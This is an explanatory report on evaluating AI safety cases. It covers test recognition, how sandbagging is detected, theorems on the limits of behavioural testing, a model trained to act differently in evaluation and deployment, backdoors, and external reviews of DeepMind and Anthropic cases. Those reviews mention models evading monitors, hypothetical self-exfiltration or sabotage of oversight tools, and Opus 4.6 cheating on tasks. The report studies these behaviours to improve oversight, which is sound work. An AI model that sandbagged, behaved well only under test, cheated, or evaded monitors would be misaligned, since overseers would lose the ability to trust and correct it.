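Replays are harder to run for agents, because the new model may take actions whose results nobody recorded. The researchers had another model simulate the missing results, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and other records. A model trying to identify the real continuation chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator had none of these materials. Guessing would give 50%, so the simulation looked real to that model, but this doesn't show that the simulated results were accurate.

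Outside testers don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also made forecasts from WildChat. These were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. An independent reviewer can therefore use WildChat to roughly check a developer's forecasts, at least for ordinary conversations.

Reflection has also given Beam a vending business to run in the company's New York office, with spending caps and human approval for bank transfers. Since these controls limit what Beam can do, the testers record what it attempts as well as what happens. The situation is real, but the stakes are too low to show how Beam would behave given an opportunity to do serious harm.

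### Removing cues and changing the model's internals

Testers can also remove a suspected cue, such as the exam format, and see whether the behaviour changes. If it does, the cue affected the original result. If it doesn't, the model may still recognise the test from something the testers didn't notice. In a sabotage test, the cue may be the opportunity for sabotage itself, which testers can't remove because the test requires it.

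Telling the model that it isn't in a test is simpler but less reliable. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, this statement cut the rate of section signs to below 1%. Telling the model that it was in deployment hardly changed the rate for exam questions, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. But this model had learned to produce the sign only when it believed it was in a test, and a more capable model could disbelieve the statement or find it suspicious.

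Testers with access to a model's internals can try to change how it represents its situation. In a method called steering, they calculate the average difference between its activations on prompts that describe a test and on prompts that describe real use, then shift its activations towards real use while it works. Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code differently in tests, and steering made it do so less often. In the experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, steering towards real use cut the rate of section signs from 5% to 0.2% on HarmBench, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on the exam questions in MMLU.

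Steering gives useful evidence if misbehaviour rises, because the original test may have made the model look too safe. Testers should compare the steering's effect with that of a random shift of the same size, since any large change to the activations might damage the model's behaviour. If misbehaviour doesn't rise, the steering may simply have failed to suppress the recognition. To check this, testers would need a reliable readout of recognition, and Donnelly and colleagues looked for one but didn't find it.

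### Whether testers can rule out sandbagging

Fine-tuning for elicitation can also counter sandbagging, because training on correct solutions can teach the model to try consistently. If the model's score then rises sharply, the original score understated what an attacker with the same access could get from it. The training may have taught the model something new instead of uncovering a hidden ability, but that distinction matters to an inability argument only if attackers can't train the model themselves.

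A score that stays low after fine-tuning is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the training may have failed to bring it out. Fine-tuning also needs correct solutions to learn from, and testers may have few for the most dangerous tasks. They can use safer tasks that need similar skills, but then the argument needs another warrant, namely that training the model to try on those tasks makes it try on the dangerous ones too.

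Other methods test for underperformance directly. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise to models' weights. Ordinary models got worse, but models that were sandbagging sometimes got better, probably because the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance. Tice and colleagues called this improvement a reliable signal. An unexpected improvement is good evidence of a hidden ability, but a lack of improvement doesn't rule one out.

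Psychologists have a test for people who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right by guessing. Someone who gets only 10 right has almost certainly recognised the correct answers and avoided them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers, which need not push the score below chance. The paper describes methods for detecting sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as still underdeveloped.

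Written reasoning can help testers detect sandbagging when a model states its intention. Reflection told Beam that having advanced knowledge would lead to its deletion, and another model monitoring Beam's output detected the resulting sandbagging with high accuracy. Reflection's comparison model, GLM-5.3-Flash, sandbagged too rarely under the same instructions to give a result. The experiment shows that a monitor can catch sandbagging that testers provoke in this way, but it doesn't show that a monitor would catch a model whose reasoning gave no sign of sandbagging.

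No current method can rule out sandbagging, but a developer can reduce the doubt by training several models to hide an ability and measuring how often its testers recover it. Suppose the testers succeed with 80% of these models, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model in the safety case is sandbagging. If the same methods find nothing in that model, the reviewer's estimate should fall to about 2%. This assumes that real sandbagging would be as easy to uncover as the kind the developer created. If the developer can't support that assumption, it should record sandbagging as a residual doubt in the safety case and rely on something other than the low score, such as monitoring or limits on who can use the model.

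## What observed behaviour says about situations never observed

Sandbagging and test recognition are special cases of a more general problem. Testers watch a model in some situations, and the developer then makes a claim about a situation in which nobody has watched it. The reasoning is usually something like "the model behaved well in these environments, so it will behave well in that one". This is often right, but it depends on three premises that are easy to leave out:

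- The tested situations represent the new one, so that anything that affects the model's behaviour came up in the tests about as often as it will in use.
- The model hasn't changed since the tests.
- The model's behaviour doesn't depend on a feature that separates the tests from the new situation.

Each of these is a warrant, and each can be false even if the test results are accurate.

### Checking the premises

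Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car tested on very little snow and then used where it snows all the time. Suppose the car makes a dangerous mistake on 0.1% of clear trips and 30% of snowy ones. If 1% of the test trips were snowy, the measured rate is about 0.4%, but the rate for an owner who drives through snow on nine trips out of ten is 27%. Testers who recorded the weather could have calculated the 27% from the same data by giving the snowy trips more weight. But this works only for conditions that somebody thought to record and that came up often enough to measure.

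Srivastava also considers the case where nobody knows which feature matters. Suppose the feature appears in a share ε of test inputs and a share δ of real ones. One model is always safe. Another does harm whenever the feature appears and otherwise behaves identically. After *m* random tests, any method of estimating the risk in real use will, for at least one of these two models, be wrong on average by at least

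(δ/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If the feature appears in one test input in 10,000 and in half of real ones, 1,000 tests leave an average error of at least 11 percentage points. With 30,000 tests, the minimum falls to about 0.6 points, because the testers have probably seen the feature by then. Srivastava chose the two models to make testing as hard as possible and does not claim that ordinary models behave like the unsafe one.

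The premise that the model hasn't changed is the easiest to check, at least for the weights, since a developer can compare the two files. But the weights are only part of the system. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) also includes the scaffolding, tools and environment, and warns that capabilities can shift rapidly when any of these changes. An agent that keeps notes between sessions can change its own behaviour without anyone updating it. The tests therefore have to cover the whole system, and the developer has to know when it has changed since testing.

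The third premise is the hardest to check. Recent models can often tell tests from real use, so some feature usually separates the two, and the open question is whether that feature affects what the model does. The feature could be unrelated to testing itself, such as the date, a language the testers didn't speak, or access to real money. More tests of the same kind can't answer this question, because none of them includes what is different about the new situation.

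### Two policies that pass every test

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns this last problem into a theorem about identifiability. A property is identifiable if no two different values of it would produce the same data. Here the property is the model's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every possible situation. The theorem needs three assumptions:

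1. The testers see the model's behaviour only in a finite set of histories, where a history is a sequence of inputs and responses.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on a signal correlated with being tested, such as the style of a prompt.
3. At least two possible policies agree on every tested history and differ on some others.

Therefore, no test limited to those histories can tell the two policies apart. The probability of any test record is the product, over all steps, of the probability that the testers send that input and the probability that the model responds as it did. The first probability is the same for both policies because the testers follow the same protocol, and the second is the same because the policies agree on everything tested. Each record is therefore equally probable under both policies.

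Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 95% chance that a model has a safe policy and a 5% chance that it has a policy that behaves well in tests and badly after release. Both policies are equally likely to pass a test, so the likelihood ratio for a pass is 1. The reviewer should therefore still put 5% on the bad policy after one pass, or after a million.

Testing can still remove a lot of doubt. Suppose the reviewer instead begins with 75% on the safe policy, 20% on a policy that is openly bad, and 5% on the one that behaves badly only after release. Thorough tests rule out the openly bad policy, so the probability of a bad policy falls from 25% to 6.25%. But all of the remaining doubt is about the policy that tests can't detect. Its probability has risen slightly, from 5% to 6.25%, because the openly bad policy has been ruled out.

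The theorem is close to a restatement of its third assumption. The proof doesn't need models that recognise tests, since it would also work for a policy that misbehaves only in an untested language. But when models do recognise tests, the two policies can respond differently to the very same request, so testers can't find the difference just by sending more requests. Santos-Grueiro does not present the theorem as a universal impossibility result, and he calls behavioural testing indispensable. The theorem establishes that a developer who wants to lower the 5% has to argue that it was too high to begin with, test under new conditions, or find evidence other than behaviour.

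### A bridge with guardrails

A toy simulation shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The bridge always has visible guardrails in the test layouts, but only half the time in the deployment layouts. One agent always avoids the lava. Another takes the safe path when it sees guardrails nearly everywhere and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent for 100,000 episodes in both settings.

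| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent did slightly better than the safe one in tests, but it failed about 97% of the time when the guardrails were missing. It is not aware of being tested. An agent that had only learned to steer by the guardrails, and had no preference for shortcuts, would also pass these tests and fail when the guardrails were missing.

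Santos-Grueiro then built a language model with the same kind of policy. He fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on about 1,500 examples in which the same request appeared with two different system prompts (the standing instructions that come before the user's message). The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" if the system prompt described an evaluation and "comply" if it described deployment. On new requests, the model chose the right label every time.

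The model did much worse when Santos-Grueiro reworded the system prompts. On 1,440 rewordings of the evaluation prompt, it refused 458 times and gave neither label the rest of the time. On 1,440 rewordings of the deployment prompt, it refused 501 times and complied once. Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that behaviour in tests reveals little about the underlying policy. A simpler reading is that the model had memorised particular wordings rather than learned to distinguish tests from deployment. The experiment shows that somebody can cheaply train a model to switch policies on a fixed cue. It is weak evidence about models that recognise many kinds of tests, and it involved only labels, not harmful behaviour.

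### Whether simpler policies are more likely

An obvious objection is that the bad policy is contrived. "Avoid lava" is a shorter rule than "avoid lava if there are guardrails, otherwise take the shortcut", and people who study induction generally give simpler hypotheses a higher prior probability. If a rule's probability halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, a condition that adds ten bits makes the policy about a thousand times less likely.

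This works only if training favours simple policies and the safe policy is the simpler one by the standard that training applies. That standard is unlikely to be the length of an English sentence. A model that already recognises tests, for whatever reason, has most of what it needs to behave differently in them, so a policy that does so may be only slightly more complex. The safe policy can also be the more complicated one. If guardrails are easier to detect than lava, "stay between the guardrails" may be the simplest rule that passes the tests.

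Santos-Grueiro replies that his experiment answers the objection, because ordinary fine-tuning produced a conditional policy from a small dataset. But he rewarded the model for behaving differently in the two settings, so a conditional policy was the simplest way to fit the data. The objection concerns models that were rewarded for good behaviour in every situation anyone checked. To find out how often those models end up with a conditional policy, researchers would have to train many of them without rewarding different behaviour in different settings, then test them in situations that the training left out. His experiment does refute the stronger claim that training can't produce conditional policies at all. But it doesn't establish the size of the prior, and anyone whose safety case relies on simplicity has to justify a figure for it.

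### Widening the tests

Testers can also test in more kinds of situations. In the lava example, one test layout without guardrails would have exposed the second agent about 97% of the time. Removing cues and varying conditions, as testers already do, shrinks the set of policies that could pass every test. Each new kind of situation can rule out policies that thousands of earlier tests could not.

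To predict behaviour in situations they have never observed, testers must vary the right feature in their tests. They can vary guardrails if they suspect that guardrails matter, but they can't vary whether the model has really been released. They can only imitate some cues, and the model may detect the imitation.

If testers can't identify the feature, they may still be able to make tests and real use look alike. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much behaviour can differ between them. Call the information that the model's inputs carry about which setting it is in *I*, and the largest possible difference in the probability of any kind of behaviour *V*. If half of all inputs come from tests and half from real use, then

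*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

If a model's only clue lets it guess correctly 51% of the time whether it is being tested, that clue carries about 0.0002 nats of information, compared with about 0.69 for a perfect clue. The probability of misbehaving can then differ by at most two percentage points between testing and real use. That limit would be reassuring for everyday errors, but a model that never failed in tests could still fail once in 50 real uses, which is far too often for a catastrophic harm. Developers also can't measure this information directly. Even if one model guesses no better than chance, a more capable one might find a clue.

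In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained several open-weight models with a penalty on internal representations that carried cues about whether the model was in a test. The models had controlled failures, including those of "sleeper agents" whose bad behaviour depends on time. The training reduced the failures with no measurable loss of usefulness, but the effect varied from model to model. Such a penalty may remove only the cues that the training procedure can detect, so the model might go on using others.

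Testing a wider range of situations is practically useless against a well-hidden backdoor, a harmful behaviour that somebody has planted behind a secret trigger. Srivastava proves that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, a person with a secret key could produce inputs that always set off the behaviour, while testers without the key would have practically no chance of finding one. The proof also assumes that testers have no way to compute which inputs satisfy the trigger. Nobody would expect ordinary training to produce such a backdoor by accident. If an outsider or a disloyal employee might have tampered with the model, the useful evidence is about who had access to the training process.

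### Evidence from training and from inside the model

Training records can distinguish two policies that no test can tell apart. Anyone who read the training data for Santos-Grueiro's language model would have seen the same requests paired with opposite labels and known immediately what the model would learn. That evidence has a very large likelihood ratio, while the test results had a likelihood ratio of 1.

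A clean training record makes it less likely that someone planted a condition that changes the model's behaviour, provided the record is complete and unaltered. But if a model could pick up a conditional policy without anyone rewarding it directly, the record might look the same either way. To draw stronger conclusions from a clean record, developers would need a theory of how training shapes behaviour in new situations, which they don't have.

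The computations inside the model are more direct evidence. A model with a conditional policy has to compute whether the condition holds and then act on the result, so there is a computation to find even when the output looks perfect. Suppose researchers have a readout of the model's activations that raises an alarm for 80% of models with a conditional policy and 10% of models without one. If the reviewer starts with a 5% probability that the model has a conditional policy, an alarm raises it to about 30%, and no alarm lowers it to about 1.2%. Either result changes the reviewer's estimate more than any number of tests that both policies would pass.

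Researchers can measure the 80% and 10% figures on models they have trained to have conditional policies, but conditional policies that arise naturally may look different, just as natural sandbagging may differ from the deliberately trained kind. A readout that detects only whether a model recognises a test would also raise alarms for safe and unsafe models alike, because a safe model may recognise a test and do nothing with that knowledge. Current readouts struggle even to detect recognition, as Donnelly and colleagues found in their artificial model. Santos-Grueiro, who argues for evidence of this kind, doesn't claim that today's tools are good enough for robust guarantees.

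A readout with known error rates could also estimate how often a dangerous condition arises in real use. Srivastava gives a standard correction for this. If the readout flags a share *q* of real inputs, catches a share *s* of the dangerous ones, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the true share is

(*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With *q* = 15%, *s* = 90% and *f* = 10%, the estimate is 6.25%. It would be zero if *f* were actually 15%, only five points higher than assumed. Srivastava also gives a formula for the number of samples needed to estimate the overall risk, but its proof relies on a correction that is valid only in special cases. The inputs have to come from real use or something very close to it, so before release the method is limited by how well the developer can imitate deployment.

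### Declaring where the system may operate

A developer can limit the claim to situations similar to the tested ones, rather than arguing that good behaviour will carry over to new situations. This is reasonable, but it requires a definition of "similar" and a way to keep the system within those situations.

Makers of self-driving vehicles define an operational design domain, a written description of the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), it can cover environmental and geographical limits, the time of day, and features of the traffic or the road. A shuttle's domain might be dry roads in one district, in daylight, below 40 kilometres an hour. The safety case covers only those conditions, and the vehicle has to stop or hand over control if it starts to rain.

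Declaring a domain splits the question of whether the tests represent a new situation into two that engineers can work on: whether the situation is inside the domain, and whether the tests cover the domain well enough. The second is still hard, because a domain with ten attributes and five possible values for each has nearly ten million combinations. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* acknowledges that nobody can list every driving situation. Test cases have to cover all the essential scenarios, and engineers increasingly describe these using ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of objects and their relations.

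Experts usually write the domain by hand early in development. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving it mathematically from data instead. This could correct a boundary that experts drew too generously, but the data only cover the attributes that somebody measured. If nobody recorded guardrails, bridges with and without them would both lie inside the domain, and an agent that depends on guardrails would fail on the bridges that lack them. A declared domain therefore helps most with the premise that the tests are representative, and much less with the premise about hidden separating features.

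### Why a general-purpose model has no obvious domain

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operational design domains for AI in general, including models that handle text and images. It notes that nobody has extended them beyond vehicle-specific attributes, and that most algorithm audits assess general properties without considering where the system will operate. A new scheme would need attributes such as the field of application and the role of the people involved.

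Such attributes are harder to check than the weather. A sensor can detect rain, but a teacher and a poisoner can send the same request for help with a chemistry lesson. If the domain excludes weapons, another learned model will probably have to identify which requests are about weapons.

The domain would also be very large, because people pay for a general-purpose model to use it in ways its developer never thought of. Buhl and colleagues expect that frontier safety cases will often have to cover widespread deployment, in which many users can do as they like. Lee and colleagues point out that the traditional method relied on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing, and that generative and agentic AI have the opposite characteristics. If the domain is as broad as "whatever users ask", any new situation falls inside it, but no set of tests comes close to covering the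 whole domain.

A safety case is easier to argue when it covers a single narrow use. Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to one repository, a short list of commands and no internet connection, and has an engineer approve every change. Ordinary software can enforce all of these limits, so nobody has to judge what a request means. This is the "safe use of AI" that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. But writing a separate case for each narrow use leaves out the open-ended chatbot, which is what most people use.

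### The argument from past use

If a model has served real users for a year without a disaster, the developer can argue that it will continue to do so. Unlike test results, this evidence comes from real use, so neither the model recognising a test nor an unrealistic environment can explain it.

By itself, however, a record of *t* hours without failure gives only an even chance of another *t*, as Littlewood and Strigini showed for a reviewer with no prior opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss how earlier confidence in a system can make the same record go further. Suppose that a reviewer is 90% sure that the system has no fault of the relevant kind, and assumes the worst about how often a faulty system would fail. The probability of getting through the next period without a failure is then at least as high as in the last column:

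| Length of the next period, compared with the record so far | No prior opinion | 90% sure beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth as long | 91% | 99.6% |
| Equally long | 50% | 97.4% |
| Ten times as long | 9% | 92.7% |

Most of the 92.7% in the last row comes from the 90% that the reviewer started with. The record adds most when the next period of use is short, which suggests increasing use gradually and letting each safe period justify a slightly longer one. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss this strategy as "bootstrapping". Its drawback is that if the reviewer was wrong about the 90%, the public discovers the mistake when the system first fails. If that failure can't be undone, a gradual release only limits how many people are exposed to it.

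Developers of learned models will also struggle to justify the 90%, because they can't verify a large neural network as engineers verify conventional software. The claim that a current chatbot has no faults would certainly be false, since people regularly jailbreak chatbots. Developers have to limit the claim to one particular kind of catastrophe and support it with evidence other than the record itself.

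A general-purpose model's record also goes out of date when developers release a new version or users start using the model differently. And it leaves out some failures because the people involved have no reason to report them, such as someone the model helped to plan a crime.

A long record can contain no occasion on which a bad policy would have acted differently from a good one. Suppose a model would copy itself to an outside server if it ever had both the access and a good chance of going unnoticed. A billion conversations about recipes and spreadsheets would look the same whether or not it had that policy, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The record would still be good evidence about how the model will handle the next million such conversations. But before letting the model manage the company's servers, the developer has to count how often the model has had that kind of opportunity, and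 the number may be zero.

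## What outside reviewers found in published cases

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published an argument that their models would not cause a catastrophe by secretly working against the company that built them, and outsiders have reviewed both arguments. The models write code and help with research inside those companies. Both developers had to infer from simulated tests how the models would behave in real work, so the reviewers spent much of their effort on whether that inference was justified.

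### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Mary Phuong published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is an inability argument about scheming. As *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it, the argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings, using them, and seeking out more.
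2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

The first step relies on a comparison with employees. Ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed at sabotage.

The second step relies on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model must find an opportunity to break the rules, take it and remove the traces. In another, it must word prohibited content so that a monitoring system misses it. In most of the awareness tests, the model can't finish a task on a Linux computer until it notices that it must change a configuration file. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two of the five stealth tests and two of the eleven awareness tests. A model with those scores has shown a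 little of both abilities, so the second step depends on DeepMind's thresholds for how many passes to allow, which DeepMind called somewhat arbitrary.

The argument is probably weaker than the words "at least one" make it look, because a model that sandbagged would spoil both sets of tests. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the model has each ability. The probability that it has both is only 0.04 if the two doubts are independent, but it is higher if sandbagging could have spoiled both sets of tests.

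DeepMind's researchers listed sandbagging among many defeaters. A model might also act faster than people can follow, or write code too sophisticated for its reviewers to understand. It might have more opportunities to do harm than an employee. The company might oversee the model less strictly than it oversees its staff, because there is too much code to read or because strict oversight costs money. The tests might be so hard that a model could fail them and still be stealthy enough to get past weak oversight. The researchers still expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months.

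### What the claim covered

The external review appeared in April 2026, long after those four months had passed. Six people each worked on it one day a week for three months, about four person-months in total. One was Stephen Barrett, who had earlier put numbers on the cyber template. Another was Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used, so the review is not an independent test of that method.

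The reviewers first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence one another. They later found that these notes, when pooled, already contained many of their eventual findings. How quickly each reviewer spotted the problems depended on their experience with AI, testing and safety cases.

The reviewers then examined the top-level claim, which was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned. The argument covered only harm through scheming. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It also hadn't said whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

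The reviewers modeled the deployed system as eleven components, including its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only the language model, but the other components can supply abilities it lacks. An agent has less to work out about its situation if its instructions describe the company's network and it keeps notes between sessions. An agent that can chain many harmless-looking actions may also need less stealth for each one.

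The reviewers also looked for ways the system could cause severe harm. In one scenario, a misaligned model helps maintain a security tool and makes it skip certain files, and months later a more capable successor exploits the gap. In another, which involves no scheming, an engineer gives a coding agent too much access, a colleague approves a change that looks fine, and an outage hits Google's cloud customers. The reviewers listed stealth and situational awareness as helpful but not necessary for this second scenario. Such accidents count against the top-level claim as DeepMind worded it, but not against a claim about scheming, so the reviewers suggested narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other kinds of harm.

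### Whether severe harm takes exceptional stealth

DeepMind's first step also contains the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers countered it with two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, though the news report they cite has "up to £2.3bn" in its headline. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, ordinary controls failed to stop a single bad change that nobody was trying to hide.

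The CrowdStrike outage refutes the premise as worded. Knight Capital is a weaker example, since its losses were less than half of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both were accidents, so they provide only limited evidence about scheming. If an honest mistake can pass review, so can sabotage that looks like one. But a saboteur also has to know which change would do enormous damage, and neither accident shows how often a moderately stealthy model would succeed. The trading scandal at the French bank Société Générale, which the reviewers mention only in passing, may be the most relevant case because the trader was deliberately hiding what he did.

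DeepMind cited sources as evidence of an expert consensus on situational awareness. The reviewers found that these sources show situational awareness is relevant to safety and comes in degrees, but they don't show that "basic" awareness is the minimum for severe harm, which the argument needs. One of the sources also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness.

The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model lacks both stealth and situational awareness, because either ability alone could be dangerous. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could do harm if its instructions contained the information it needed. A model with awareness but no stealth might persuade employees to relax their oversight. Showing that the model lacks both abilities is much harder than showing that it lacks at least one. If the doubt about each inability is 0.2, the doubt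 about the combined claim could be as high as 0.4, ten times the 0.04 that the original argument seemed to leave.

### What the test scores support

The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results supported each claim. They used words instead of likelihood ratios, because their estimates would have been subjective and the tests overlapped. The two people who did the rating found that it helped them examine the evidence from different angles, but they didn't find the ratings themselves directly useful.

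| Claim | Support for stealth | Support for situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the ability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
| The model does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| The model lacks the ability in deployment | Weak | Weak |

The test scores are better evidence of how the model performs on DeepMind's tasks than of what it could do at work. Only two of the five stealth tests, removing traces and getting past a monitor, provide much evidence for DeepMind's claim. A model could fail the long strategic test simply because it plans badly. In the decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time, which is, if anything, weak evidence against an inability claim.

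Nine of the eleven awareness tests depend on changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the set as about three distinct tests. Each test also takes place in a single session, although an agent with memory can learn about its situation over many sessions. The tests record only what the model does, so a model that understood its situation and chose not to act on it would get the same score as one that understood nothing.

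The review lists 20 defeaters, and DeepMind had already noted ten of them. DeepMind deserves credit for this, and the reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit. But an acknowledged defeater weakens an argument as much as an unnoticed one. To treat the ten as residual doubts, DeepMind would have had to estimate the risk from each and explain why it was acceptable, and it did neither.

### Three counter-cases

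The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which Bloomfield and Rushby propose as a remedy for confirmation bias. The reviewers tried to show only that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm.

The first counter-case is that the tests can't show that a model is unable to do something. Its six arguments concern sandbagging, the narrow set of tasks and the general weakness of black-box tests. Any one of them, if strong, would be enough to make the case.

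The second is about human oversight. DeepMind did not say who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. Unlike thousands of employees, thousands of copies of a model can share the same fault, and together they can write more than anyone can read. People also start to trust a system that is usually right, so they check it less carefully. If the company uses the model to write its monitoring software, the model could attack the oversight itself.

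The third counter-case is that testing a product is never enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. Test results don't automatically apply to the next update, so someone has to control changes. Someone also has to check the testing software, which a model working inside the company might be able to alter. A developer that relies on oversight has to show that it will keep that oversight in place under commercial pressure to relax it.

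The first two mostly combine points from the list of defeaters into one argument. The third adds more, because DeepMind made no claim about change control, and a reviewer who went through its claims one by one would miss that omission.

### Whether anyone relied on the case

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind. Phuong explained the top-level claim before they started, and the company could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers therefore couldn't tell whether DeepMind had no hazard analysis or had one it hadn't published. With closer contact, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing material instead of building their own versions.

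They also couldn't find out whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model card, a short document published with the model, cites the case, but a later version of the company's safety framework calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision and found that it fell short, but they did not find that the model was dangerous. If the case was only research, most of their findings identify work still to do. They describe the gaps as typical of the whole field.

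### What METR accepted about Anthropic's models

Anthropic's risk reports are structured much like safety cases, with a conclusion, a few key claims and evidence for each. METR reviewed three of them and had access to unpublished material. Two of the three reports concern sabotage, meaning actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Examples include hiding a backdoor in code, poisoning the training data of its successors and copying itself to an outside server.

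The first report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with that conclusion. It accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. It mostly agreed that the model could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

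METR's main reservation was that some concealment is simple. A model could learn in training not to mention a misaligned goal, as a kind of habit, and might recognise a test without reasoning about it. Its written reasoning would then look innocent, and its behaviour in tests might too. METR thought this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

METR also discounted some of the supporting evidence. Anthropic had cited the model's vulnerability to jailbreaks as a sign of limited ability, but METR saw hardly any connection between the two. In other trials, auditors had found misbehaviour that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. This did not surprise METR, because the misbehaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The trials were therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic would catch something rare or subtle.

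The second report was about Claude Opus 4.6, and METR was less satisfied. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists four key claims:

1. Anthropic's training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals.
2. Anthropic's alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment.
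4. The model's limited ability to plan and to reason in secret would make it very hard to do ambitious harm despite the safeguards.

METR agreed with the first, second and fourth claims, but was "uncertain" about the third. This uncertainty also weakens the support the second claim provides, because that support depends on the third claim. If the model could hide dangerous goals, a clean assessment is only weak evidence that it has none.

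Much of Anthropic's evidence came from artificial scenarios, some of which gave the model a tempting chance to misbehave. METR expected the model to recognise that they were artificial, and wanted to know how often it did and whether that changed its behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it had not tested the two models in exactly the same way. Such cheating is far less serious than a hidden plan, but the fact that the assessment missed it suggests that it could have missed other things too.

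METR thought the evidence was thin even for the fourth claim. Anthropic had not tried hard to elicit the model's ability to reason in secret. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring when their written reasoning was turned off.

### The survey of sixteen employees

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey to argue that Opus 4.6 had limited autonomous abilities. It reported that none of 16 employees believed better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, however, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. These five changed their answers only after Anthropic contacted them again.

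The same survey was the main evidence in the part of Anthropic's February 2026 general risk report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from the model automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey more closely and found that the lowest estimate employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If every employee had thought the chance was 40%, their answers would still have counted as evidence that the risk was very low. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that their answers would help decide whether the model had crossed one of Anthropic's safety thresholds. METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because developers in its own experiments were poorly calibrated about how much AI helped them.

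One of the five employees had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR (2026) considered this a significant issue in its original review but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR also questioned whether the conclusion follows from the survey. Even if AI can't replace researchers completely, it could run all the experiments while people choose the direction, and that alone might speed up AI progress dangerously.

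### Whether the conclusions survived

METR accepted the main conclusion all three times, although it had more serious objections to the later reports than to the first.

| Review | Significant issues left | Least favourable verdict on a claim | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 3 | "Mostly agree" | Accepted |
| March 2026, Opus 4.6, sabotage | 6 | "Uncertain" | Accepted, with help from the record since release |
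| May 2026, Opus 4.6, automated research | 4 | "Uncertain" | Accepted because of outside evidence |

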